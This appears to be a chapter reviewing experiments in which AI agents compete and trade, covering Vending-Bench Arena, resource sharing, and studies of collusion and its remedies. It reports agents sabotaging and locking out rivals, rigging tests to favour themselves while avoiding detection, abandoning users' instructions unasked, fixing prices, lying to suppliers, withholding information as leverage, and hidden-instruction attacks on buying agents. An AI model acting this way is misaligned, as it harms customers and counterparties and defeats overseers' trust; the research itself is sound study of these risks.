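Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a game of this kind in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than other models and avoided punishing others when doing so would reduce their own payoffs. This behavior lowered the group's payoffs and their own. A selfish agent that understood the repeated game should have avoided this, so the reasoning models may have been mistakenly reasoning as if the game had only one round. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites the result as evidence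 that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

### Competing for a server

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power. In each of five rounds, every agent requested between 2 and 8 units, and more computing power improved its work. If the total request exceeded 20, the server gave each agent

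request × (20 / total request)².

If all five agents ask for 4 units, they each get 4. If one asks for 8 instead, it gets about 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If all of them ask for 8, each gets only 2. An agent gets the most by asking for 8, whatever the others request, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Huang and colleagues compared three prompts. The first put the agent's own work ahead of avoiding overload, the second reversed the order, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The second and third prompts reduced overload but did not eliminate it. Some agents kept their requests high and relied on the others to cut back, even though every agent received a report on the overload after each round.

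The first prompt gives an agent good reason to ask for 8 units. Under the second, the agents' main goal was to avoid overload, and they failed even though they could have avoided it by asking for 4 units each. Selfish instructions therefore can't explain all of the overload. The experiment repeated each condition only three times, and the agents might have done better with more rounds to adjust.

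Anthropic observed a more extreme version in its August 2026 experiments, when agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents quickly set up programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

Anthropic attributes failures like this largely to the similarity between copies of one model, which also helped its pricing agents match prices. When one copy makes a bad decision, the others often make it too. Agents that could communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Identical programs that can read each other's code could use their similarity to guarantee cooperation, but similarity alone doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic suggests a central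 forum where agents could agree on rules, although it expects the results to depend on the model and its instructions.

Agents that cooperate may shut others out. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, agents A, B and C each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, but they shared only 20 hours of cheap computing time. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. A moved C ahead of B in four of six trials and never helped B. When this favour was free, A and C tended to ally, finishing both their jobs and leaving B unable to complete its own.

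Huang and colleagues count this as a failure, but their rules make the comparison with taking turns less clear. Taking turns would have let all three agents finish the first stage but left none with enough resources for the second. The alliance completed two whole jobs while B lost out, so whether it did harm depends on how much weight B's loss is given. The harm to outsiders was much clearer in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026).

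### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Agents can also come into conflict because their users want different things. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a Claude model each had instructions to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

Every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another's work, locked one another out of the system and disguised their own programs. Some did this even after noting in their reasoning that the others might be real colleagues.

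Anthropic classified the endings as force, in which one agent locked the others out; passivity, in which all but one gave up; truce, in which all three agreed on a way to stop; or no settlement. The outcomes varied greatly by model:

| Model | How the episodes ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or without a settlement |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours |
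| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce |

In many of the truces, agents apologized, removed the harmful programs and asked a person to decide. The 98% figure is a large improvement, but it measures only how the episodes ended. Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce. On a real company's system, the lockouts might have caused damage by then. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

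A truce may not serve the users either. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest over which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its private reasoning not to get caught. The two losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions without asking them. An agent would have served its user better by stopping at the first sign of conflict and consulting a person.

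These agents had no payoffs of their own to maximize. They caused harm by pursuing their users' instructions too single-mindedly, so making each agent more obedient to its user would not have prevented the conflict.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the conflict of interest. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that required information held by other agents. Each agent could send copies of its information without penalty, and a public list showed which agent held each piece. The researchers told every agent to maximize the group's total revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting finished work immediately.

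Yadav and colleagues also ran tests in which they automated either the requests or the replies. When requests are automated, a low score suggests that agents aren't sharing. When replies are automated, it suggests that agents can't ask for the right information or submit the work. The table gives scores for six of the eight models as a percentage of the simple program's output.

| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
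|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 did much worse than the less capable o3-mini. Across all eight models, there was no significant relationship between general ability and performance, though eight models are too few to rule one out.

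Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini withheld information. The evidence is strong for o3, which called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip" although the game had no bargaining. About 39% of its private notes included plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none of the notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The evidence against o3-mini is weaker because it answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game. Its output fell only when the system automatically asked every holder for every missing piece, and the model may have struggled to keep up.

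Sharing didn't affect an agent's own earnings, so a purely selfish agent would have had no reason to share or to withhold. When the researchers gave senders a selfish reason to share, by paying them a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece, o3's output rose from 17% to about 49% of the simple program's. The bonus made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's output and slightly reduced Claude Sonnet 4's.

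Explicit instructions to request everything needed, answer requests and submit work immediately also nearly doubled GPT-5 mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. Some of the withholding may therefore have come from a poor understanding of what cooperation required. Hiding other agents' earnings and some other records helped several models but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%, perhaps because it had used that information to coordinate.

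Even agents that share a goal and talk freely may fail to combine what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as which candidate to hire. The facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

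## Markets in which language models sell, negotiate and persuade

The sellers in most of the pricing experiments did little more than choose a price each round. A shopkeeper also has to find and negotiate with suppliers, answer complaints and persuade customers to buy. Each of these jobs gives a self-interested agent more ways to earn money, honestly or dishonestly. Researchers have begun to test language models in markets that include these jobs.

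### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a language model run a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The model is told to maximize profits and its bank balance, and that only the year-end balance will count.

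In the Arena version of Vending-Bench, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers almost always choose the cheapest option. The market is therefore close to Bertrand competition between sellers that can communicate with each other.

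Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in the July 2026 round the agents knew their rivals were AIs but saw only human pseudonyms. The agents could complain to a simulated management, which accepted their reports but never acted on them. An agent could therefore fix prices or break a price-fixing agreement without being fined.

### The 2026 rounds

In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel, according to the website Claude World. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 4.6 also steered competitors to expensive suppliers, months later denied having done so, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

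OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat the next Claude model, Opus 4.7, in April. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs' Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, but Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson gave much the same account in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. He called GPT-5.5 "basically clean" and said it won simply by offering lower prices.

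Opus 4.8 behaved better in May but lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Andon Labs describes mistakes that could explain the loss and had little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted supplier prices about twice as high, often left its machine mostly empty, and charged well above its competitors for a Coke even after sales stopped. It did better in the single-player test when Andon Labs reduced the amount of reasoning it did, possibly because it then ran out of memory less often.

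Opus 4.8 also behaved only partly better. It still joined cartels, and after one agreement it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It threatened a price war against a rival that undercut the agreed price. When it declined to collude, it usually wrote in its notes that it feared a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics. A model that refuses only because it fears penalties may start colluding once it learns that management never imposes them.

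In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 started every cartel in the five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later proposed it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

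Five runs are very few, so Andon Labs also looked at its other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's.

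### A price floor that lasted a day

The July round matched Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. Once the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it charged $2.14 too. Sol then asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for undercutting.

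Such a deal is fragile because a seller can profit by undercutting the others. Suppose 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly if prices are equal. At $2.15, each seller makes 65 cents on 30 bottles, or $19.50 a day. If Sol alone drops to $2.14, Sol makes 64 cents on 90 bottles, or $57.60. After the others match the new price, each makes $19.20 a day. Sol would gain $38.10 on the first day and lose 30 cents on each later day, so the losses would take 127 days to cancel the gain. Matching a one-cent cut is therefore a very weak punishment. The Q-learning sellers punished a price cut with several rounds of low prices, which made cheating unprofitable.

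The agents kept making deals anyway. Opus 5 proposed that each seller stock different products, then turned down another price floor because it might break US antitrust law. It also offered a truce while privately planning to keep undercutting on its most profitable goods. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Andon Labs counted 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. After abandoning one deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 said nothing for a week while Kimi K3 faced low prices from both rivals.

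Opus 5 also went beyond its assigned business by setting itself up as a wholesaler. It offered rivals discounts if they followed its retail prices and threatened a price war if they refused.

In the newest round, from September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among the three models in four games. In an earlier round, Opus 5 had suggested or joined a cartel in each of its six games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time. But all three models lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it hadn't paid for, and xAI's Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

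### Whether misconduct paid

| Round | Result | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds |
| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 joined cartels but otherwise behaved well |
| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat Fable 5 | Fable 5 started every cartel |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Price-fixing and broken agreements |
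| September | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | No collusion, but all three lied to suppliers |

Press reports have confused the July result with a different one. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a balance of $11,182 for Opus 5 in the game against Sol and Kimi K3. That figure is the model's average in the single-player test, which has no rival sellers to collude with. It was a record at the time, but GPT-6 Astra has since averaged $15,515. Opus 5 came second in the Arena.

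Collusion doesn't appear to have helped the models that pursued it most. Fable 5 finished last in June, and all three sellers in September ended with more money than the winner in July. But these comparisons are weak because the models also differ in how well they find suppliers and negotiate. A good test would run the same models with and without the ability to email one another.

Starting a cartel might backfire in this market. If two sellers raise their prices and a third stays out, customers go to the third. GPT-5.5 never joined a cartel, so it could have profited from its rivals' agreements.

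Lying to suppliers was more reliably profitable, at least on individual orders. Opus 4.6 falsely promised a supplier that it bought exclusively from them and got a 40% price cut. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for sodas when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. Refusing refunds also saved Opus 4.6 hundreds of dollars over the year, by its own account, though in a real business some of the customers it refused wouldn't have come back.

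Misconduct wasn't necessary for a high score, though. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra, which holds the single-player record, never lied. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure in its text or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. The rule is sensible, but it may miss lies by models whose written reasoning reveals less.

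The models often identified the setting as a simulation, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer who wasn't real. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers accept this limitation and regard the results as individual observations rather than a firm ranking of the models' reliability. Petersson replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. TechFeed points out that standard audits don't combine a profit motive, competitors and weak supervision, and that part of Andon Labs' business is finding what such audits miss.

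Success in the simulation may not carry over to real business either. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems invent businesses and compete to make real profits. One of these businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503.

### Training on an audience's choices

Andon Labs suspects that models misbehave when their training has rewarded it. *Moloch's Bargain*, a 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou, tests this more directly by training models to win over an audience and measuring how their honesty changes.

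The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A second language model simulated an audience of people with different backgrounds, who read competing texts, commented on them and chose one.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with two methods. In the first, they trained each model to write more like the texts that had won. In the second, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments, so that it could learn why a text had won or lost. Neither method rewarded lying, and they instructed the models to stay truthful. The trained models then competed with the originals.

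| Task | Gain in success | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media posts | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The last row looks much worse than the others partly because disinformation was rare to begin with. It nearly tripled, from about 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, but more than 95% of posts still passed the test.

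A language model also checked each text against its source and flagged claims that the source didn't support, and the researchers reviewed a sample of its decisions by hand. This method works well for clear inventions, such as a pitch that says a product is made of silicone when the description doesn't mention the material. But it is a poor guide to how much harm a false claim does. If an article reports at least 78 deaths and a post says 80, the post is inaccurate, but few readers would be seriously misled. Populist rhetoric is a separate issue, because a candidate can use it without saying anything false.

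The results also don't show that the false claims caused the extra sales. Training may have taught the models to write more vivid and specific pitches, which could sell better but also contain more errors because they include more details. Researchers could test this by removing the false claims from winning texts and checking whether the audience still prefers those texts.

The simulated customers never received the product, so they couldn't return it, leave a bad review or buy elsewhere next time. Real sellers face these penalties, which should make lying less profitable for products that people buy often and can easily judge. Voters and news readers have fewer chances to find out that a claim was false. The theory that competition makes biased AI providers honest assumes that users know how each model behaves, but the simulated audience had only the texts to judge by.

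Competition could still push all sellers towards less honest models. The gains in the table come from competing against an untrained model. If every seller trains its model in the same way, no seller should expect to gain customers from the others, but the models will still be more deceptive than before. A seller who refuses to train would lose sales, so this is a multipolar trap of the kind Alexander described.

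### How buying agents choose

Better buyers might protect themselves from dishonest sellers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a simulated market in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves certain dishes and has outdoor seating. It searches a directory, messages businesses, receives offers from their agents and pays for one. The researchers measured each customer's gain as the value the customer placed on the purchase minus the price paid.

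The strongest models came close to the best possible result when the search tool gave them a good list of businesses, but they made much worse choices when they had to search through many options themselves. Most models didn't contact many more businesses when they were shown more, and customers often ended up worse off.

Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received. Responding first helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as having a better offer. Hadfield and Koh discuss the hope that shopping agents will make markets more competitive. This tendency undermines that hope, because an agent that takes the first offer doesn't compare it with others.

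If agents take the first offer they receive, sellers have a reason to compete on speed. Suppose two restaurants serve the same meal for $20 and $15, and the more expensive one replies a second sooner. The customer's agent would choose the $20 meal, and the customer would pay $5 more to get dinner a second sooner. The cheaper restaurant would gain much more from faster software than from its lower price, so both restaurants would spend money on speed.

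Some buying agents were also easy to manipulate. The researchers gave businesses fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions aimed at the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks, but the same attacks could lead GPT-4o and some smaller open models to send their payments to the dishonest business. The models in these tests are now more than a year old, and newer ones may choose better. Designers could also fix part of the problem by collecting all offers before showing any to the agent, which would remove the reward for speed.

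### Agents trading real goods

Anthropic's Project Deal let AI agents trade employees' real possessions. The company gave 69 employees $100 each to spend, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled with one another without checking back with the employees. They made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

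Voluntary trades should usually leave both people better off. If a lamp is worth $10 to its owner and $30 to a colleague, selling it at any price in between creates $20 of benefit. Many such trades never happen because finding a buyer and agreeing on a price takes too long. An agent that does this work for a few cents makes small trades worthwhile. The size of the benefit is hard to measure because the price doesn't show what the item was worth to the buyer or the seller.

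The company also ran parallel versions of the market to test whether a stronger agent gets its owner a better deal. In some of them, it randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Opus also got $2 to $3 more when selling an item and paid $2 to $3 less when buying one. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively made no clear difference.

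A few dollars is a large share of the gain on items this cheap. If the lamp sells for $20, buyer and seller each gain $10. If the seller's stronger agent gets $22.50 instead, the seller gains $12.50 and the buyer $7.50. The buyer still benefits from the trade, but gains a quarter less. Some of the extra deals may also have come at other people's expense, because each item could be sold only once.

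People with the weaker agent understandably didn't notice their disadvantage, and rated their deals about as fair as people with Opus did. A buyer who pays $22.50 for a lamp they value at $30 sees a good deal, not the $20 price a better agent would have got. Anthropic could compare the two agents' results only because it ran several versions of the same market.

The participants were volunteers at one AI company who traded with colleagues and spent the company's money. Strangers might bargain harder, and the gap between agents could be larger or smaller for a flat or a car than for a lamp. But if people can't tell that their agent is weak, they have no reason to replace it, and companies are no longer under pressure to improve weak agents.

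Those who do find out may have to pay for a stronger agent to keep up. If the lamp's buyer upgrades too, the price should return to about $20, and both people will have paid for a better model without changing the split. The upgrades would be worth their cost only if stronger agents also found trades that weaker ones missed.

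## Experiments that change the rules or the agents' objectives

A market of AI agents can produce harmful outcomes because its rules reward harmful conduct or because its agents have the wrong goals. Researchers can find out which matters more by changing one and holding the other fixed. If the rules decide the outcome, selfish agents should behave well under good rules, and changing the agents' goals should make less difference.

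### An economy of selfish actions

Most learning programs have one decision-maker, which chooses among actions to maximize a single score. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the decision-maker with a market. Each possible action is a separate agent that maximizes only its own profit. At every step, the agents bid in a second-price auction for the right to act. The winner carries out its action, collects any reward that follows, and sells the next turn to whoever wins the next auction. Its profit is

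reward + next winning bid − second-highest bid in its own auction.

(The full formula counts the next bid slightly less because it comes later.)

Suppose a robot is in a corridor. Reaching the goal is worth 10 points and every move costs 1. Square B is next to the goal, and square A is one step further back, against a wall. An agent's honest bid is the most that the robot could still earn if that agent moved it now:

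| Robot's position | Bid for moving right | Bid for moving left |
|---|---|---|
| Square B | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| Square A | 9 − 1 = 8 | 8 − 1 = 7 |

Moving right has the highest bid on both squares, so the robot goes straight to the goal. The agent that wins on A bids 8 because the move costs 1 and it can sell the turn on B for 9, so it needs no information about the goal. Chang and colleagues prove that when agents bid honestly, the best action always gets the highest bid.

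In an ordinary second-price auction, bidding honestly is the best strategy whatever the other bidders do. Here, the value of a turn depends on later bids, so honest bidding is only a Nash equilibrium, meaning it is best if the others also bid honestly. There are also bad equilibria. If an action worth 1 point bids 100 and an action worth 2 bids nothing, the worse action wins for free, and the better one would have to pay 100 to replace it.

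Bids can also form a bubble, because the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest. On square A, the agent for moving right could bid 1,000 and still pay 7. The agent for moving left would then expect to receive 1,000 for bringing the robot back from B to A. It would win every auction on B, so the robot would never reach the goal.

Chang and colleagues solved both problems by giving each agent an identical copy to compete with. On square B, the two agents that move right both bid 9, so the winner pays 9 and breaks even. In the version that worked best, the seller also received only what the buyer paid, so an inflated bid could not create money.

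In a test with a row of six squares and a reward only at the end, markets without copies failed to learn the best route. The version with copies and matching payments learned it fastest. When the researchers moved the reward in a two-room maze, a market of ready-made skills adapted faster than a single learner with the same skills.

The idea dates back to the 1980s, and Eric Baum used it in his 1996 Hayek machine, where agents also traded the right to act and those that ran out of money were removed. Baum saw that an agent's best bid should equal the long-run value of its action. According to Chang and colleagues, nobody had proved that selfish bidding in such a system could solve the whole task.

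Their result shows that self-interested agents can produce a good collective outcome, but the designers controlled far more than the rules of a real market. The agents could only bid, and each learned to maximize its profit on the current auction alone. Agents that also valued future profits could collude. On square B, for example, one of the two agents for moving right could choose not to compete so that the other paid 7 instead of 9, and they could take turns doing this.

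### A written ban and enforced fines

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment in which language models ran two such firms and were told to maximize long-run profit. Each firm could make two products. Firm 1's costs were $40 a unit for product A and $50 for product B, and Firm 2's were reversed.

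The price of each product was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit produced by all firms combined. In the one-shot Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. Firms can therefore collude by dividing up the products, without communicating.

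The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions banned colluding, dividing the market and restricting output. In the third, a program monitored output and penalized firms, first with warnings, then by taking 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit. It could also suspend a firm that persisted. Firms could regain good standing by behaving well for several rounds. Each condition had 90 runs, using three small models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, alone and in pairs.

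| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more under it. Penalties reduced collusion for every model and pair.

Penalties can work on a selfish firm because collusion stops being profitable once p × S is at least the extra profit from colluding, where p is the firm's estimate of the chance that the program will catch it and S is the fine. Here, the extra profit is about $356 a round. The lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, which is enough if the firm expects to pay it about 56% of the time. At the next level, the fine is $1,350 and about 26% is enough. The firms seem to have learned this partly from experience, since the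 program took action against at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs.

The collusion score has a serious weakness, because a lower score doesn't prove that buyers paid less. It measures how much each firm specializes and how far one firm dominates each product, and the program used the same measures to decide whom to punish. Suppose both firms made 30 units of each product. Both prices would still be $70, and each firm would earn $1,500, more than in equilibrium. But the score would be 0, the best possible, because neither firm would specialize or dominate. The program also had an alarm for firms whose output stayed too similar, which might catch this.

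The firms facing penalties also received a notice each round with advice, such as to make both products. The firms under the written ban received no such advice, so the fines may not be the only cause of the better results.

### A warning, a hidden penalty and an extra seller

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) measured prices directly in the two-seller market from Fish and colleagues' experiments. It used DeepSeek-V3.1, an openly available model, with the same two versions of the instructions, one stressing profit and the other sales.

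Garra tried three remedies. The first was a warning in the instructions that a regulator was watching. The second automatically deducted a penalty that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, without telling the agents why their profits had fallen. The third added a seller that picked random prices close to the competitive level.

| | Average price, profit wording | Average price, sales wording | Nash price |
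|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Extra seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

Under the profit wording, prices stayed above the Nash level in six of seven runs with the warning, three of seven with the penalty, and none with the extra seller. Seven runs of a single model are too few to rank the remedies confidently, but, as in the Cournot study, words alone were the least effective.

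The penalty probably worked because the agents failed to find the most profitable way to collude. Collusion was still profitable, since by the penalty's formula two sellers that held their prices at 1.65 would each keep about 26.9 per round after penalties, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price. A more capable pair might settle at 1.65. A higher penalty would remove this incentive, but the regulator has to know the Nash and monopoly prices to calculate it. A real regulator would have to estimate these prices, which researchers can work out from the demand formula.

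In Garra's experiment, the extra seller brought prices down even though its own prices weren't especially low. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, adding a third seller that also maximized profit led all three to charge the monopoly price. The results may differ because Garra's extra seller set its prices at random and so could not join the others in keeping prices high, though the two studies also used different models. A regulator would have to pay somebody to run such a seller, and Garra notes that pushing prices below the Nash level may be excessive.

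Changing the wording of the agents' instructions, with no remedy in place, lowered the price from 1.73 to 1.40, a bigger drop than either the warning or the penalty produced. But the firm writes those instructions, and it earns more with the profit wording.

### Agents that steady a price war

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) changed the agents but kept the rules the same. In its first market, five firms run by language models sell the same good for a simulated year. Each unit costs $1, overheads are $2 a day, and a firm that runs out of cash closes permanently. About 30 customers arrive each day, compare some of the firms and buy from the cheapest of those.

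When each customer compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt, but none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. In the Gemini and GPT markets, firms undercut one another until most had failed, and prices then rose to about $3.50. Prices in the Sonnet market settled at $1.94. All three models had the same market rules and instructions, so the rules alone can't explain the difference.

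Bankruptcies became more common when customers compared more prices. The reason is how sharply sales then depend on being cheapest. If all five firms charge slightly different prices, their daily sales are roughly as follows:

| Firms each customer compares | Cheapest firm | Second | Third | Fourth and fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 each |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

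When customers compare every firm's price, a firm that charges one cent more than the cheapest sells nothing. The simulation also takes 5% of each firm's cash every day as tax, so a firm with no sales uses up its initial $500 in about 51 days. Every firm therefore has to undercut its rivals, and even prices above $1 can ruin them. If five firms share the customers equally, each needs to charge at least $1.33 to cover its overheads.

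This result seems to contradict the usual view that comparison shopping helps buyers, because buyers gain at first but lose once only one firm is left. They lose partly because the simulation doesn't allow new firms to enter. In a real market, a price of $3.50 for a good that costs $1 to make would attract competitors.

Karten and colleagues then replaced some or all of the firms with "stabilizing" firms, instructed to keep prices above cost and not match rivals' price cuts. When each customer saw only one firm, making three of the five firms stabilizing reduced bankruptcies to 13–20%. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms failed even if every firm was stabilizing, because a firm that prices above cost can still lose customers to a rival with a slightly lower price.

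Training had a larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, by trial and error in simulated markets, rewarding it for market health as well as profit. They started with only stabilizing firms and made the markets more competitive as the model improved. A score for market stability rose from 0.39 to about 0.63. The survival rate of ordinary firms that shared a market with the trained ones rose from zero to 68%.

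It is less clear that customers benefited. Prices settled near $2, well above the $1.33 that five equal firms would need. A firm that refuses to follow price cuts behaves much like a loyal member of a cartel. The study's overall score wouldn't show whether customers were worse off, because it combines bankruptcies, price swings, fraud, market survival and profit, but not what customers pay. The trained model ranked first of 20 on this score, which is unsurprising because the researchers trained it for that purpose.

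The experiment is also a poor test of whether selfishness was the problem, because selling below cost and going bankrupt isn't in a firm's interest. The training may have made the model better at pursuing profit rather than less selfish.

### Agents that distrust sellers

In the second market, 12 sellers offer used cars to 12 buyers, who can't check a car's quality before paying. One dishonest agent controls several of the sellers, as in the false-name problem from auctions, and also advertises poor cars as better ones. When buyers' ratings ruin the reputation of one name, the agent opens a new one that starts at 0.8 out of 1.

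The cheat took less than 5% of all revenue with three dishonest names and 10–17% with nine. With nine, trade also fell by about 40% as buyers became wary. The dishonest names' reputations fell to 0.4–0.5 while the honest sellers' stayed near perfect, but ordinary buyers didn't make full use of this information.

Karten and colleagues instructed some buyers to compare each seller's price and reputation with the quality it claimed. When one dishonest seller used six names, the instructions cut that seller's share of revenue by about 30% and brought buyers close to breaking even. Training a buyer raised its rate of spotting dishonest sellers only from 88% to 92%.

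These sceptical buyers were just as selfish as the ordinary ones, but they protected their own money better, and honest sellers probably gained as a result. Karten and colleagues kept the rule that makes the fraud cheap. Abandoning a ruined name would be much less profitable if a new one started with a low reputation or cost several thousand dollars to open.

### Markets designed for AI agents

Two proposals from Google DeepMind would use rules like these on a much larger scale. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI agents trade in a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets with controlled connections to the human economy. The agents might have their own currency, so that a crash among them would be less likely to spread to the human economy. A completely sealed market would be useless, since people want the agents to book real hotels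 and do real research. How open the market becomes depends on many companies and governments, none of which can decide it alone.

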